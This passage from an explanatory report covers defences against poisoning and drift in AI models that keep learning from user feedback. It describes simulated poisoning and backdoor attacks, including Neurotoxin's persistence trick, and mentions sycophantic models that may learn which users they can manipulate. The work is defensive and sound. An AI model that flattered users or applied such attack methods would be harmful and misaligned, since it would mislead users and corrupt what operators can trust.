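None of these checks helps if developers can overrule them whenever user ratings are good. In April 2025, expert testers had doubts about a new version of OpenAI's model, but a user trial had good results, and OpenAI released it. A release gate is a rule, set in advance, that blocks a new version if it fails a particular test. For sycophancy, the gate could block any new version that agrees with users' mistakes more often than a fixed earlier version does, however popular the new one is. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Cheng and colleagues want regulation that could include audits of this kind before a model is released.

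Experts can't review every version of a product that changes as often as Composer. Cursor relies on automated tests before each release, but its engineers discovered the drop in edits by monitoring the product. An operator that updates this often could release routine versions once they pass automated tests and have people examine the model every week or two, with the authority to stop further updates.

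### When the change is what users want

Some of what looks like drift may be improvement. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities can differ from users'. If users reward shorter answers and the model's answers get shorter, the system is working as intended. A fixed reference model or a panel of experts may preserve the tastes of the people who chose it.

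Jackson and colleagues argue that real users of coding models are harder to fool than an artificial test because they are trying to get something done, and that each trick the model finds exposes a fault in the reward that engineers can fix. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) also argues that direct feedback reflects what people want and is harder to game than a reward model's predictions. In a live test of OneRec-V2, a video recommender, training on user feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for a reward model. But watch time can't show whether people were glad to have watched. Users can judge quality better in coding, because they can see whether the program works.

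Deferring to a chatbot isn't always a problem. Someone who asks one to choose a restaurant, for example, loses nothing of value. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings they found could reflect a lasting human wish to hand over some decisions.

As with organised campaigns, a majority of users can settle matters of taste but not matters of fact, such as whether a booking succeeded. For questions that fall between taste and fact, the operator can show a random sample of users both versions, explain what changed, and ask them again after they have experienced the results.

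The majority's preference also doesn't have to apply to everyone. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode partly by planning several default personalities, so that people who enjoy a warmer style can have it without imposing it on others. In the 60/40 example, this would satisfy both groups. But a model that adapts to each person can also learn which people it can manipulate, so every personality has to pass the same honesty tests, and those tests have to include vulnerable users.

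## Testing the limits and judging the evidence

A correctly designed limit can still fail in the product, because a later step in the software may undo it or a small permitted change to the model may have a bigger effect than expected. An operator can find many of these failures by testing before release and monitoring a few measurements afterwards. An assessor, such as an auditor or a regulator, then has to judge how far the results support the operator's claims.

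### Checking that the code applies the limit

Errors are especially likely where software reweights feedback after limiting it. Suppose the example service multiplies updates from people who write in rare languages by five, so that the model learns those languages faster. If the software multiplies after clipping, each of them can push the model by 0.0005 a day instead of 0.0001. An attacker could then raise the combined daily push of ten accounts from 0.001 to 0.005 just by changing their language settings. The software should apply any weights before it clips, or the operator should include the largest weight when calculating the limit.

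Engineers can check the averaging step by running it twice on the same day's records, replacing one source's update with zeros the second time. If the software divides by 10,000 both times, the two results can't differ by more than 0.0001. They should try this with sources likely to cause trouble, such as one with 500 records, one with extra weight, and one whose records reach the training set by two routes.

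A method from privacy research can check the whole process. NIST describes how auditors add easily recognised artificial examples, called canaries, to the training data and then look for traces of them in the model's output. One version uses artificial devices that send random updates, and compares the direction of those updates with the direction the model moved.

The operator of the example service could add an artificial source, or canary, whose update has length 1 and a random direction. Its push of 0.0001 would stand out because noise from honest sources is much smaller along any single direction. A reading of 0.0005 would show that the canary had five times its proper weight. Engineers should run this test on a copy of the model. They also need some artificial ratings to test the steps that turn records into updates, which a ready-made update skips.

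### Retraining without chosen sources

The operator can also remove all the feedback from some sources, retrain the model and compare its behaviour with the original's. According to NIST, Nelson and colleagues used an early form of this test on spam filters. They tested each training message and excluded any that made the filter less accurate.

Testing every source separately at the example service would take 10,000 retrainings and could still miss a coordinated attack. If ten accounts promote the same claim, removing one may change nothing, because the model still learns the claim from the other nine. It is better to remove groups of accounts, such as the heaviest contributors on one subject or accounts opened in the same week. Influence functions can suggest other groups by estimating which training examples most affected a particular answer. NIST discusses influence functions as a tool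 for attackers, but they are just as useful for defence.

The operator should also remove random groups of the same size, because training is partly random and two models can differ even when they learn from the same data. Suppose removing ten random accounts changes between three and nine answers on a test of 2,000 questions, while removing ten accounts from the same week changes 40 answers, most of them about one company. Someone should then read what those ten accounts from the same week sent. Their owners may be attackers or the only users who know the subject.

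This test measures the influence existing sources have had. A service with no limits could pass it if nobody had attacked the service, so the operator also has to simulate attacks.

### Simulated attacks

In a simulated attack, the testers should have everything the attacker has under the threat model, including 365 daily rounds. Software can replay recorded feedback with the hostile sources added, so the testers don't need to wait a year. If each round takes an hour, the test takes about 15 days.

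A replay uses ratings of answers from a model that nobody had attacked, so it leaves out the thumbs-downs that false answers would have received. It therefore tends to overstate the effect of an attack on a popular subject, but it could understate the effect of an attack that teaches the model something users like, such as flattery.

The testers should design their attacks around the limits. NIST reports that researchers who designed attacks this way broke 13 published defences against inputs that fool a finished model. Zhang and colleagues provide code for 15 poisoning attacks, including three in the table.

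| Simulated attack | What the hostile sources do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steady push | Send the same full-length update every round | Budgets and decay |
| Rare subject | Promote a false claim about something few honest users mention | Caps on each subject |
| Near-copies | Send feedback that is similar but never identical | Removal of duplicates |
| Neurotoxin | Change only the parameters that honest updates hardly touch | Whether the effect fades after the attack stops |
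| Distributed backdoor | Each teach one piece of a trigger, which the attacker later uses whole | Searches for accounts that act alike |
| Mimic | All copy one honest source | Whether an attacker can inflate one group's influence |

NIST describes a real incident involving near-copies. People submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and caused the service to misclassify that family.

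The Neurotoxin attack matters for an online learner because its effects may last. A model usually forgets a backdoor if the hostile sources stop taking part, but NIST notes that backdoors last longer in the parameters that training uses least. Neurotoxin finds these parameters from the smallest values in the model's gradient. It also keeps its updates short enough to pass clipping.

The report on each attack should include how often it succeeded, how long the effect lasted and how the model performed on ordinary questions. Fendley and colleagues recommend several measures of ordinary performance, because accuracy alone isn't enough to judge a model that writes text. They also point out that researchers have hardly studied attacks that remove data. For example, an attacker could report honest accounts as fake so that the operator discards their corrections. A limit on each source's feedback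 doesn't prevent this, so this kind of attack needs its own test.

If every simulated attack fails, the test itself may be faulty, so the testers should repeat the attacks with the limits switched off. They should then turn the limits back on and add hostile sources until an attack succeeds. If that takes only 12 sources, the operator has almost no margin for error, but if it takes 400, a mistake in counting the attacker's accounts matters much less.

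Even in a sound test, if all 20 attempted attacks fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That figure applies only to attacks like those the testers tried.

### What honest minorities lose

The same software can measure how much the limits delay corrections from honest users. The testers plant a known mistake in a copy of the model, add ten simulated sources that correct it, and count the days until the model gives the right answer. They do this once with the limits and once without. If the limits raise the wait from five to 60 days, ten real people with a valid correction would face a similar delay.

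The result is most useful when compared with the result for an attack of the same size. If ten attackers need 60 days to plant a false claim and ten honest people need 60 days to remove one, the limits have slowed both groups equally.

The operator should also compare the two versions of the model separately for each language, region and major subject. A hundred test questions per group is too few, because each answer is worth a percentage point and chance alone could move the score by several points. NIST describes attacks on a subpopulation in which the number of poisoned examples needed is proportional to the group's size, so small groups take the fewest examples to attack. The groups that lose most from a strict limit may therefore be the ones that most need protection.

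### Signals to watch after release

Once the limits are in use, a few measurements can show whether something has changed. The operator needs several weeks of normal values first.

| Signal | Normal value at the example service | Possible sign of trouble | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sources at their daily quota of five | About 10% | A jump on one subject, or many accounts that send exactly five items | A news story or a new feature |
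| Share of updates that clipping shortens | Roughly constant, with a fixed threshold | A sudden rise, or the same accounts every day | People whom the model serves badly |
| Agreement among new accounts' updates | An average of length 0.1 for 100 unrelated updates of length 1 | A much longer average | A school class that joined together |
| Failures on fixed test questions | Small changes in both directions | A steady rise compared with the model from 90 days ago | Answers in the test that have become outdated |

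A small attack will not show up in totals for the whole service. Ten attackers among 10,000 sources can raise the share of sources at their quota, or the share of clipped updates, by at most 0.1 percentage points. The operator should therefore break the figures down by subject, language and account age. In the small-company example, 20 of the 35 sources send their full five items, so the share at quota rises from zero to 57% on that subject while barely changing across the service.

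When the clipping threshold follows the median update length, about half the updates will always exceed it, so the operator should monitor the threshold itself rather than the share of updates clipped. If the threshold rises for weeks, updates are getting longer, and attackers can also send longer updates without having them clipped.

The easiest way to measure agreement among new accounts is to average their updates. If 100 new accounts send unrelated updates of length 1, the average has length 0.1. If ten of them send identical updates instead, the length rises to about 0.14, and with 30 it rises to about 0.31. The test is much better at finding large groups, so an attacker who opens a few accounts each week may escape it.

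Fixed test questions are good at revealing attacks that damage the whole model. NIST says standard measures such as accuracy usually expose these attacks, but it calls attacks on a few chosen answers "notoriously challenging to defend against". The test questions need to cover rare subjects, and the operator should keep the questions secret because an attacker who knew them could leave those answers unchanged.

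### Releasing in stages and undoing damage

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users before releasing it to everyone else. This can catch obvious faults before they affect many people, but it is weak against a narrow attack. If honest users normally send 15 items a day about the small company, 1% of them will send about one a week. Good ratings during the trial aren't enough either. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had received good ratings in its trial.

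The operator also needs checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's parameters. The trainable part takes 40 megabytes, so a year of daily checkpoints takes about 15 gigabytes. The example service can easily keep daily checkpoints for as long as it expects an attacker to persist. To repeat the training later, it also has to keep the feedback, settings and software version for each round. Storing a year of feedback creates a privacy risk, which the operator should weigh against the ability to repair the model.

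Rolling the model back to an earlier checkpoint takes effect quickly but may not last, because any hostile feedback still in the training data can teach the model the same thing again in the next round. Before training resumes, the operator has to remove that feedback and restore any reward model, clipping threshold or reference model that changed during the attack. A rollback also discards everything the model has learned from honest users since the checkpoint.

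To recover those lessons, the operator can replay the later rounds without the hostile sources, which takes just under four days for ninety one-hour rounds. Replaying is the most reliable way to remove a source's past influence, although some of the remaining feedback may come from honest people responding to answers that the attack had changed.

A faster method subtracts the total of a source's past updates from the model's parameters. The result is approximate, because later updates from honest sources depended on the model the attack had altered. The method also doesn't work for a chat model trained on a reward model's scores. The operator would have to repair the reward model and then retrain the chat model.

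Both methods require the operator to know which sources to remove. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack noticed after release to the training examples that caused it. Searching the model for hidden backdoors is less dependable. NIST cites research showing that a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural pattern in the data without further assumptions about the attack. Staff can practise by planting a harmless false claim in a copy of the model and timing how long colleagues take to trace and remove it.

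### One claim, worked through

The operator can turn these tests into a claim that an assessor can check. For the example service, the claim might be:

*No 10 sources can raise failures on this test set by more than 1 percentage point in 90 days, compared with training for the same period without them.*

Suppose the test has 2,000 questions and a model trained without the ten sources fails 80 of them. Under the claim, the attack can raise that number to at most 100.

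Ten sources can push the model by a calculated 0.001 a day, or 0.09 in 90 days. The canary and the tests of the averaging step support this figure by showing that the software applies the limit.

No equally simple formula gives the effect on answers, but the operator can search for the most damaging change of that size. Software calculates which direction increases errors on the test questions fastest, moves a copy of the model slightly in that direction, and repeats this until the copy is 0.09 from its starting point. Suppose the worst copy fails 94 questions. The search may have missed a worse one, so this doesn't prove that 94 is the maximum, but it is stronger evidence than a few failed attacks. The operator should repeat the search from several checkpoints, because the model keeps changing.

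Suppose the most successful simulated attack adds 11 failures. That is within the permitted 20 for these questions, but an assessor will usually want to know about similar questions too. If the attack made 30 correct answers wrong and 19 wrong answers right, the standard error of the difference is about √(30 + 19) = 7. The upper end of the estimate is then 11 + 1.64 × 7, or about 22 failures, which is 1.1 percentage points, so the test is too small to support the claim for similar questions. With 8,000 questions and the same rates, the upper end would be about 0.84 points, which is within the limit.

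The claim also depends on assumptions that may stop being true.

| Assumption | What would void the claim |
|---|---|
| The attacker has at most ten sources | Signs that one party runs more accounts |
| Each source has a weight of 1/10,000 | A fall to 5,000 sources, which doubles the push, or extra weights after clipping |
| The server adds a plain average with a step of 1 | A larger step, a switch to Adam or a new reward model |
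| Honest feedback doesn't amplify the attack | Users who start rewarding the false answers |
| The tests used a model like the current one | A new base model, or a large change through honest learning |
| The simulated attacks are about as strong as real ones | Publication of a stronger attack |
| The test questions are secret and relevant | A leak, or a new language that the questions don't cover |

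Even if all these assumptions hold, the claim covers only 90 days, while the threat model includes an attacker who keeps going for a year. Repeating the claim every 90 days doesn't solve this, because each new period starts from a model the attacker may already have changed.

The claim could also hold even if the attack the operator fears succeeded. If 20 of the 2,000 questions concern the small company, the model could get every one of them wrong and the overall share of false answers would rise by no more than one percentage point. The operator therefore needs a second claim about individual subjects, such as a limit on the share of false answers about any one company.

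### What the rules require

Official rules and guidance contain little about how much influence one user should have. The EU AI Act, NIST's taxonomy and the US guidance on medical devices cover poisoning or learning after release, but none requires or recommends a limit per source.

Only the EU text is binding. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems that keep learning after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, meaning "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". The article also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, but the operator can choose the methods.

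A limit on each source's influence would be good evidence that an operator meets the duty on poisoning, but much weaker evidence that it meets the duty on feedback loops. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that such loops arise when a model's outputs change the data it later receives. Honest users can cause them too, so an operator would also need tests for drift.

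*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An ordinary chat assistant isn't high-risk just because it learns from its users.

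NIST calls its taxonomy voluntary guidance. It warns about online learning and lists clipping as a possible defence, but says that clipping and differential privacy usually reduce accuracy and don't protect completely. It doesn't specify a threshold, a quota or how many hostile sources a system should withstand.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices describe future changes to an AI model in a predetermined change control plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer with an approved plan doesn't need a new marketing application for each change it covers. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), isn't binding. Continuous learning was still untested in practice when the FDA issued an earlier version in December 2024. Healthcare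 Dive reported that an official had said the previous month that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device.

Of these texts, the FDA's 2024 version of the guidance most closely resembles the testing described above. It suggests "guardrails" that define the range of automatic updates. It says manufacturers should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, which helps reveal slow drift. They should also keep test data separate from development and not release a change that fails its acceptance criteria. If their quality checks exclude data, the FDA asks how they will keep the device accurate for the people it serves. The same question applies to quotas and clipping.

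The guidance also asks what prevents someone from maliciously adding or deleting data, or overtraining the model on repeated data. A quota would be a natural part of the answer, but a manufacturer could instead rely on access controls and duplicate checks. The FDA's interest in data poisoning seems to be growing. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in the agency's cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including some about data poisoning.
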